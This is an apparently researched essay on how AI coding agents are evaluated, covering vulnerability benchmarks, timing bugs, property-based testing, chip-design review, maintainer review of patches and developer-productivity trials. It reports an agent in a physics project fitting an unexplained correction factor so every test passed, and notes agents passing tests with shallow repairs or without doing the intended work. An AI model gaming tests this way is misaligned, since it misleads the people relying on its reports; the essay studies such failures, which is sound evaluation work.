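These programs may not crash, and their results can look plausible, so such bugs can survive for a long time. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes a harmful optimisation, dating back to at least 2006, in GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

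Evaluators often lack the specialist knowledge too, and experts are scarce and expensive. Evaluators therefore look for an oracle that can stand in for an expert.

### Crashes and memory errors

A program that tries to read an eleventh booking from a list of ten has made a mistake, whatever the list is for. In C and C++, the program may carry on with whatever is in that part of memory. A sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program, stops the program and reports the error. But a sanitizer would never report the faulty overlap check.

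Sanitizers suit security research because memory errors cause many serious vulnerabilities. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) used them to grade 920 tasks from 139 open-source projects, with a median of 613,227 lines of code. The agent gets the project and the tools to build it, but no hint of where a vulnerability is. It has to find one, supply an input that triggers the sanitizer, and fix the code without breaking the project's tests. In an easier version, the agent gets the input and the crash log and only has to fix the code.

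| Model | Found and repaired any vulnerability | Also repaired the reference bug | Made the repair when given the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

The models repaired bugs about equally well, so most of the difference between them came from how well they searched for bugs. Each run was normally limited to $10 and 90 minutes. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.6's score by 25 points.

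Any vulnerability counts towards the main score, because the sanitizer confirms that the error is real even if it isn't the one on the evaluator's list. The agent can stop after finding one, so the 22.2% doesn't measure how many of the known bugs GPT-5.4 could have found. The main score also includes a few shallow repairs, which add a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying fault.

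*SEC-bench Pro* leaves the agent less to discover. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it from reports of vulnerabilities that developers had already disclosed and fixed. It has 207 vulnerabilities in two browser engines, V8 and SpiderMonkey, and 137 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of vulnerability they contain and what kind of error to expect. It then has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the bug. This is difficult, but it tests whether the agent can reproduce a known bug more than whether it can find a new one.

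In the original tests, GPT-5.5 did best, solving 58.4% of the tasks. It solved 77.4% of those in the Linux kernel but fewer than half of those in either browser engine. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that rise may come from a different set-up, since OpenAI had earlier measured GPT-5.5 at 63.1% rather than 58.4%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

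A crash shows that something is wrong, but not always which bug caused it. GPT-5.5 crashed V8 in 58 tasks, but only 49 of those crashes came from the intended bug. A common remedy is to count a crash only if it disappears once the developers' fix is in place. Lee and colleagues found that this rule would have rejected 204 of the 464 valid solutions in their tests. In some of these, the fixed program stopped with a harmless error message, which didn't count as a clean exit. In others, the program still crashed because the developers' fix was incomplete.

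They instead ran each input on the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest version, and had a language model decide whether the evidence pointed to the intended bug. The model accepted 451 of the 464 solutions they judged valid in a manual review, and four they judged invalid.

### Bugs that depend on timing

A booking program can give the same room to two people who reserve it at the same moment. It checks that the room is free for one person, checks again for the other, and then saves both bookings. If either request had arrived a little earlier, the program would have refused the other, so a tester could run the program hundreds of times without seeing the bug.

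The number of possible orders grows quickly. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and perhaps only a few of those cause a failure.

Grading a repair is also hard, since a passing test may be luck. If a bug shows up in one run out of 1,000, an unrepaired program has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 runs in a row. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A bad repair might also make the failure rarer without removing it, or leave two threads waiting for each other forever.

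DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench* is designed to test agents on nearly 200 real timing bugs from Go, Rust, C and C++ programs. It will grade agents separately on finding each bug, triggering it reliably and repairing it. Timing bugs have no common crash signal, so each one needs its own check for whether the faulty behaviour occurred and whether the repair removed it. As of its last update in July 2026, the benchmark was unfinished and had no results.

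Evaluators who rely on a general checker can include only the bugs it detects. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) describes a test set of 43 timing bugs, which excluded any bugs that its checker could not handle. A high score on such a set is weak evidence of how well a model would do on bugs the checker misses, which may be the ones a team most needs help with.

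Small examples can also make timing bugs look easier than they are. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) cites evidence that leading models reliably detect these bugs in short programs. The paper's own agent investigated failures in a database with about 406,000 lines of code. The order in which the threads had run was recorded only in the state of the running system, so the agent couldn't have learned it from the code. A test of whether agents can debug such failures therefore has to let them observe the running program.

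### A second implementation

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can compare two programs that should give the same answer. For the overlap check, the second program could be a slow one that lists every minute of both meetings and looks for a minute they share. For (1,2) and (2,3), it would list minute 1 and minute 2 and find no overlap. The faulty check returns true, so at least one of the programs must be wrong. But if one person wrote both programs and misunderstood the rule about end points, they could agree and both be wrong.

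Compiler testers often run the same program with and without optimisation and compare the output. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) uses a related check. Agents wrote small programs meant to trigger known compiler bugs, and the researchers kept only those for which the buggy and fixed compilers produced different results.

Compilers seem to be harder for models than ordinary software. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on 334 bugs in LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers depend on. Each bug made the compiler crash or change a program's meaning. No model truly fixed more than 21% of the bugs, although the same models did well on SWE-bench Verified. That was in March, so newer models may do better.

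*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a detailed example of what a comparison can miss. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code for 12 working days while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The tests compared the new program's output with that of an established program. Of the 15 problems Nguyen recorded, the agent solved ten without help, mostly by tracing a wrong number back to its source. It solved another two faster because Nguyen noticed that some values were the wrong size.

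The other three needed a physicist's judgement. The agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions adjusting a design that treated a certain damping effect as the same in every direction, and so could not represent the physics. When Nguyen suggested in general terms that the design might be wrong, the agent defended it. Once Nguyen explained that the damping depends on direction, the agent rebuilt that part of the program in one session.

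Two of the nine outputs were still off by 1% to 2%. The agent tried different values for a correction factor, found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%, and submitted the program with all its tests passing. But 0.27 didn't correspond to anything in the theory. It fitted the one set of cosmological conditions used in the tests and would have given wrong predictions for others. Nguyen asked what the number meant and rejected it. The correct formula didn't need a correction factor.

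This is a single project with one supervisor, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But it shows how an agent that can see the reference answers may fit them without getting the science right. Comparing the programs under conditions the agent hasn't seen would make that harder.

### Relations between answers

Sometimes there is no second program, but the evaluator knows how two answers from the same program should be related. Testers call this a metamorphic relation. For example, if every road is two-way, the shortest routes from A to B and from B to A must be the same length. A route planner that gives 12 km one way and 13 km the other has a bug, even if nobody knows the true distance.

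Swapping the two meetings in the booking program should not change whether they overlap. Testing this relation would catch the half-finished repair that changed only one of the comparisons, because the repaired program's answer for (1,2) and (2,3) depends on their order. The test would miss the original bug, which gives the same wrong answer in either order. Likewise, a route planner that doubled every distance would pass the two-way test.

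The relation also has to be true. On a map with one-way streets, a correct route planner would fail the same test. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers usually guess their relations or collect them from other people, so some may be wrong. The paper covers programs that find the cheapest or best plan, where many relations can be proved mathematically. For example, adding a restriction can never make the cheapest delivery plan cheaper. Language models can propose relations for other fields, but *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) cites an earlier study of nine software systems that found people still needed to check them.

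### Properties that should always hold

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every permitted input, and a tool generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks it. A rule for the booking program could be that a meeting never overlaps one that starts when it ends. The tool would soon find a pair that breaks this rule, such as (1,2) and (2,3). Such rules can come from metamorphic relations or from the documentation.

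Thinking of good rules takes time and knowledge of the field. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues gave that job to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. It followed six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a file, a function or a larger module.
2. Read the code and its documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code claims to have.
4. Write tests for them.
5. Run the tests and decide whether each failure is a bug or a mistake in the test.
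6. Write a report if the bug seems genuine.

The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports and judged that 56% described valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and that 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

The true share of valid reports is probably lower, because the sample came from the 80% of reports that Opus 4.1 itself had scored highest. If none of the other 20% were valid, the share would be about 45%. Before the reviewers discussed their answers, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that they often lacked the knowledge to tell whether a report was right.

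A ranking by the model did help. Of the 21 reports with full marks on a later scoring guide, the researchers judged 18 valid.

One of the agent's best finds was a bug in NumPy. The Wald distribution describes quantities that can't be negative, but NumPy's function for drawing random numbers from it sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors. The maintainers accepted a fix. It takes some knowledge of statistics to know that a negative number is wrong here.

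Another report was mistaken because the agent lacked such knowledge. The agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The function can give the date in the old Julian calendar, while Python works out the day of the week as if the date were in the modern one. They did agree that this was confusing.

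### Specifications and proofs

A formal specification is a mathematical description of what a program must do. For a program that sorts a list, it could require the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. A proof checker can confirm, step by step, a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, which no amount of testing can show.

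The proof shows only that the program meets the specification. If the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. So an expert has to check that the specification describes what people want, although that may be much easier than checking the program.

*Proving the Wrong Program* examines systems that prove mathematically that a computer ran a program correctly. If the compiler mistranslated the program, the proof can still be valid, but it covers the faulty translation instead of what the programmer wrote.

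Few projects have a formal specification. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that infers rules from the code that should always hold, then tries to find an input that breaks one. If it finds such an input, either the code or the inferred rule is wrong, and the agent has to work out which.

### Reviewing chip designs

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in languages such as Verilog and simulate them before manufacture. *VeriBugBench* (2026) explains that a fault may need a particular sequence of inputs to trigger it, and that the wrong signal may appear only several clock ticks later. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether models can find such faults by reading the design alone.

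The benchmark has 114 pairs of small designs. Each pair has one correct and one faulty design for the same written specification. Most of the faults are mistakes that language models made when writing the design. The reviewing model receives one design at a time and decides whether it meets the specification. Mahmud tested 12 models, and these five show the range.

| Model | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
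|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted no more than 3.5% of the faulty designs, so a test with only faulty designs would have made nearly all of them look excellent. Many of the false alarms came from partial knowledge. Models misapplied Verilog's rules about how many bits a value has, or invented timing requirements that were not in the specification.

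Some models also gave a verdict before they had worked out the answer. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

The simulator also made mistakes. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "faulty" design worked like the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the faults the models seemed to have missed, so Mahmud removed them. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only nine of 504 planted ones in the same designs, which suggests that testing with planted faults would overstate how well reviewers do.

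The best models know enough Verilog to review a small design with a complete specification. Real chip projects are much larger. *HWE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 417 repair tasks from such projects and attributes some of the agents' failures to the need to coordinate changes across several parts of a project.

### Cases that need an expert

Past bug reports contain expert knowledge that evaluators can reuse. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a tool that uses 7,466 old reports to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The tool found 31 bugs that caused no crash, including some that produced wrong results and could spoil a model's training without anyone noticing. More than half of the 31 involved several functions working together.

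Experts can also write new cases, but they have to avoid planting mistakes that a reader can find without understanding the subject. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) notes that simple algebra can expose a flipped sign in a physics paper. It recommends errors that are consistent with the rest of the mathematics but physically wrong, such as a formula used outside the range where it holds.

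*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of scientific code, with 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 fields. One of them is the chemistry program with the wrong density cutoff. In another, the code gives different energies for two descriptions of the same crystal, although the energy can't depend on the description. The agent can run some of the tests while it works. Hidden tests then check the same science on new cases, with different sizes, coordinates or boundary conditions.

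Some tasks require the agent to repair a known bug from a vague description, others to investigate a scientific anomaly whose cause is unknown, and the rest to connect several parts of a program.

| Agent's model | Visible tests, average score | Hidden tests, average score | Passed every hidden test | Known bugs | Unknown causes | Connecting parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% | 38.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% |
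| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 73.2% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% | 34.6% | 46.9% | 38.9% |

The last three columns show how often the agent passed every hidden test in each group. Opus 5 scored 96.6% on visible tests and averaged 75.1% on hidden tests. This is a fairer comparison than the one Xu and colleagues make between 96.6% and its overall score of 47.9%, which counts a task as failed if a single hidden test fails. The drop to 75.1% is still large, so a scientist who relied on the visible tests would often accept a faulty repair.

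All eight agents did better at investigating unknown causes than at repairing known bugs. The two groups of tasks contain different programs, so this doesn't show that hiding the cause makes a task easier. The agents also started from a visible anomaly, so these tasks don't test whether they would notice a problem on their own.

Lack of scientific knowledge explains only part of the difficulty. Xu and colleagues assigned a main cause to 639 failures across the eight agents. In 177 (28%), the agent misunderstood the science or knew only part of it. In 211 (33%), the repair was incomplete or did not fit with the rest of the program, which can happen in any software.

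The researchers also gave agents extra scientific guidance on 91 of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 tasks with the guidance and 15 without it, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have relied too much on the explanation it was given. Every agent already had the definitions it needed for each task, so the comparison doesn't show how agents would do with no scientific information.

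### Does success in security carry over?

Some of the ability needed to find vulnerabilities should also help with finding other bugs, because any search for bugs involves following data through unfamiliar code. Models can also find bugs without a crash to guide them. The agents that Paina and colleagues tested mostly found faults in a program's logic, and a panel of other models judged most of the agents' reports valid. In Mahmud's test, the best models judged about 97% of chip designs correctly without running them.

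But a sanitizer also gives an agent feedback as it works. The agent can keep trying inputs until one triggers the sanitizer. In scientific software, the closest equivalent is often a set of visible tests, which agents can pass with a wrong repair. Nguyen's agent worked well as long as it could use a wrong number to decide where to look, but went wrong once it had made the numbers match. Shi and colleagues say their method could work with any automatic oracle, but acknowledge that logic errors and timing bugs do not trigger a sanitizer.

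The scores don't settle the question, partly because the benchmarks test different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 79.1% on SEC-bench Pro, which requires an input that triggers a bug, and 40.3% on SWE-bench Science, which requires a repair that passes every hidden test. Models are also improving quickly at scientific work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

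A more direct test would have the same agent search one scientific program for both memory errors and wrong formulas, with the same budget for each. If it found far more of the memory errors, evaluators could give it a reliable check for the formulas, such as a metamorphic relation, and measure how much the gap shrank.

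## How can real engineering work be measured?

In most of the tests so far, a repair counts as good if the program then behaves correctly, but an engineer's employer expects more. Suppose the owner of the booking program writes, "Let people book a room for a regular meeting." The request doesn't say what should happen if somebody else has the room in the third week, so the engineer has to look for a precedent in the project, ask, or make a sensible choice. The new code should also fit the project's conventions, for example by calling the existing overlap check instead of duplicating it, because somebody might later correct only one copy. The engineer also has to judge when the job is finished, since people will want to cancel one meeting in a series even though the owner never mentioned it.

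Although a hidden test can cover the third week, it can't easily show whether the code will be hard for the next person to change. Chains of requests, as in BOBA-Bench, measure this only indirectly. Evaluators have tried to approximate real work more closely by writing long new tasks, using private company code, having maintainers review the results, and measuring how quickly developers work. The more realistic methods tend to cost more and are harder to repeat.

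### New tasks for existing projects

DeepSWE, made by Datacurve, a company that sells coding data for training AI models, has 113 long tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that people wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Models are therefore less likely to have seen the answers in training. An agent also can't look up the project's own fix, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) notes in its account of a talk about the benchmark.

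New tasks also avoid a problem with old pull requests. OpenAI points out that many of these grew out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the description, code and tests don't always match. Someone who writes all three from scratch can make them match, but the result will be tidier than most real requests.

Each task has its own hand-written checking program, which tests what the software does regardless of how the code is organised. For the regular meetings, the program might create a weekly meeting and then try to book the same room in the third week. Any solution that refuses the second booking would pass that check, whatever its functions are called.

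On the public leaderboard, every model runs in the same simple harness without internet access and attempts every task four times. The score is the average share of attempts that pass. Timeouts count as failures, but faults in the evaluator's equipment don't. The highest score on Mercor's *DeepSWE* page is 71.4%, so the best agents can already complete most of these tasks.

DeepSWE is easy to repeat, and outsiders can examine it closely. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page offers 36,289 individual results, which show where models differ task by task. But the tasks are public, so later models may be trained on them. The grading checks also give no credit for code that is easy to maintain, so a solution that copied the overlap check into three files could get full marks.

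### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In DeepSWE, the agent extends a project whose structure other people chose. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) leaves all of those choices to the agent. The agent receives a working program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 original programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code.

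The running program serves as the oracle. An agent rebuilding the booking program could book a room from 1 to 2, then from 2 to 3, see that the program accepts both, and so learn the rule about end points without reading it. But it has to think of trying that pair, much as an engineer has to think of the right question to ask a customer.

Yang and colleagues used agents to build the tasks in four steps:

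1. Compile an open-source project into a runnable program.
2. Write tests by running the program on many inputs and recording what it does. The agent that writes them can read the source code, and it keeps adding tests to reach parts of the code that the earlier ones missed.
3. Discard any test that the original doesn't pass every time, or that a dummy program passes.
4. Remove everything except the program, its documentation and any sample files the agent couldn't make for itself.

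This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. On a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. That is good coverage, but a test can run a line without detecting a mistake in it.

None of the nine models fully rebuilt a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Passing every test is an extremely strict standard when there are so many. An agent with a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all only about 2% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, but a nearly complete program can still count as a failure. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

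The agents were poor judges of when they had finished. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent handed in its program before reaching the limits of six hours and 1,000 steps. GPT-5.4 typically used only 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one go.

The new programs were also organised differently from the originals. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median was 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Many programmers would find a few very large files hard to work with. But short code is not a fault in itself, and some of the missing lines probably belong to features the agents never built. ProgramBench can show these differences, but it doesn't grade them or measure speed or memory use.

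A run is cheap compared with the work it replaces. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, or about $760 for all 200. But the method is more repeatable than realistic, because few engineers have to copy a program they can't read, and those who do can usually ask someone what it is for.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks in the same format, made after the company audited the original set and found recurring problems, including duplicate tests. If 300 of a program's 770 tests checked the wording of its help messages in slightly different ways, an agent that copied the messages and built nothing else would pass 39% of the tests. Vetto has five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts, then removes tests that repeat one another.

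Other agents look for leaked source code and unfair tests, and try to get points without doing the work. A second group fixes the problems these agents find, and people make the final decision on each task.

Removing duplicate tests makes partial scores more meaningful. It doesn't change whether a program passes every test, because a program that passes one of two identical tests also passes the other. Partial scores matter especially in training, where they reward a model for progress, and Vetto also promotes its tasks for training.

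### Private company code

Companies' own code is harder to obtain, but it is useful for testing because it isn't on the public internet and contains rules that make sense only in that business. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other firms. One of these firms runs an event-organising app with more than 200,000 users.

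In the sample task, a billing service is sending invoices without tax. Some of the businesses that use it set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some charge none. Certain customers are exempt regardless of how the business handles tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem and still issue the invoice. Once a customer pays, it has to report the sale to the tax service under the right invoice number. The instructions describe what the owner wants but not which files to change, and the agent has to discover how the company stores this information.

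Specific Labs tested eight models, each in a harness that companies use for everyday work. Every model attempted each task eight times, for 80 attempts per model and 640 in all. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Harness | Resolved | Successful attempts out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% | 27 |
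| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% | 13 |

The evidence is weaker than the total of 640 attempts suggests, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all 80 of a model's attempts were independent, the margin of error on the top score would be about 11 percentage points either way. If the model either always solved a task or never did, 80 attempts would provide no more information about other tasks than ten would, and the margin would be about 30 points. The true margin is somewhere in between.

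The comparison between models is somewhat more reliable, because they all had the same tasks. But Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by only four successful attempts, and a single task could account for that difference.

Ten tasks are enough to show that there are jobs at real companies that the leading models usually fail. They can't show what share of company work the models could do, because Specific Labs chose the firms and the tasks, and a different ten might give very different scores. A larger set would help, but each new codebase needs a licence, working copies of the services it depends on, and someone who understands the business.

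Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from checking the grading. Specific Labs says its checks require only behaviour that is described in the instructions or that an agent could reasonably discover. Outsiders cannot confirm this without access to the code, and a benchmark also helps to advertise the company that makes it. An independent auditor with access to the tasks would make the results more convincing.

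### Would the maintainers accept it?

People who use the work can judge it by standards that nobody has managed to write into a test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The most detailed evidence about code comes from a study published in March 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (METR, 2026). It tested whether maintainers would accept patches written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by five models. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they would any other pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

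Reviewers don't always agree, even about good code. To allow for this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

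The size of the gap depends heavily on those 47 human patches. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Using its other figures, the adjusted gap would be roughly 17 points at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, so the maintainers were stricter than the tests in either case.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or didn't fix the problem even though they passed the tests. In the booking program, for example, an agent might leave the overlap check unfixed and add an exception for back-to-back meetings to the booking page. A test that used the page would pass, but a maintainer would probably reject the patch, because any other code that called the overlap check would still get the wrong answer.

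The reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed both tests and review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in many more of its failures, the worst problem was poor code quality. A score that counts only accepted patches would have shown little of that progress.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch in response to comments, as a human contributor usually can. Better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. METR was lenient in one respect, because it told the maintainers not to require new tests, though many projects require them. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may well be larger or smaller now.

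The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR review covered 18 tasks in which the human version changed more than 500 lines on average, but METR's own staff did the reviewing and looked at only one model.

Maintainer review is a more realistic test than automatic checks, but it takes maintainers' time for every new model, and reviewers might disagree. Publishing the patches with the reviewers' comments would let other programmers check the decisions. Reviewers also have to be independent, which they rarely were in Hua's study because the developers merged most of their own pull requests.

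### Do developers finish sooner?

Whether a maintainer accepts a patch without corrections does not show whether the patch saved time. To measure time savings directly, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

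Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys, which METR (2026) calls cheap but flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about numbers accurately.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

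| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

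For example, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would cut the time by 10% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, an average saving of 24%. If the developer submits only the first eight because the other two would be too tedious without AI, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the tasks that AI speeds up most never enter the trial.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Time was harder to measure too, because developers often did other things while an agent worked.

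*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates what the speed-up might have been if the missing tasks and developers had been included. The estimate is about 20%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. This suggests that including them would not necessarily have shown a very large average benefit, but the estimate depends on guesses about tasks that nobody observed.

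One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, all participants tried to make the same program for training a language model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

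Nobody had to work without AI, and METR rather than the participants chose the task. But the pilot measured only the difference between two models on one job. The result is also easy to measure, since anybody can time a program. Researchers would need to test many more tasks, including some with less obvious goals, before they could conclude much about engineering in general.

Records from companies cover far more work than a trial could. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Developers became more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less.

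With agents, this happened because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. A trial that timed only the writing of code would not have measured this extra work, because it falls on a different person. Comparisons based on such records could also reflect other changes at the same firms, because firms choose when to adopt AI. The data are also proprietary, so the results are hard for others to check.

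### How long a task can a model complete?

METR converts benchmark results into time horizons, a unit that people can picture. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The model itself usually takes much less time.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

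chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. These figures imply a b of about 0.67. On the same curve, a model will fail some two-hour tasks but has a 20% chance of completing one that takes a person 96 hours, or more than two working weeks.

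The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 November 2026, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

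Long tasks are the main difficulty. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR introduced in January would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had to estimate the human time for 26 of those because it had not timed anyone doing them. By May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but paying several experts to spend weeks on each one would be very expensive. With so few long tasks, a single faulty one can shift the result. METR also has to review successful runs by hand because some agents pass without doing the intended work.

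Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doublings of the time horizon could hide periods in which models improved faster or slower.

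The human times also come from people who were new to the task, so an engineer who knows the project might finish a "one-week" task much sooner. METR suggests thinking of the horizon as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in that time. Most of METR's tasks are clearly specified and graded by a program, but few tasks at a company are.

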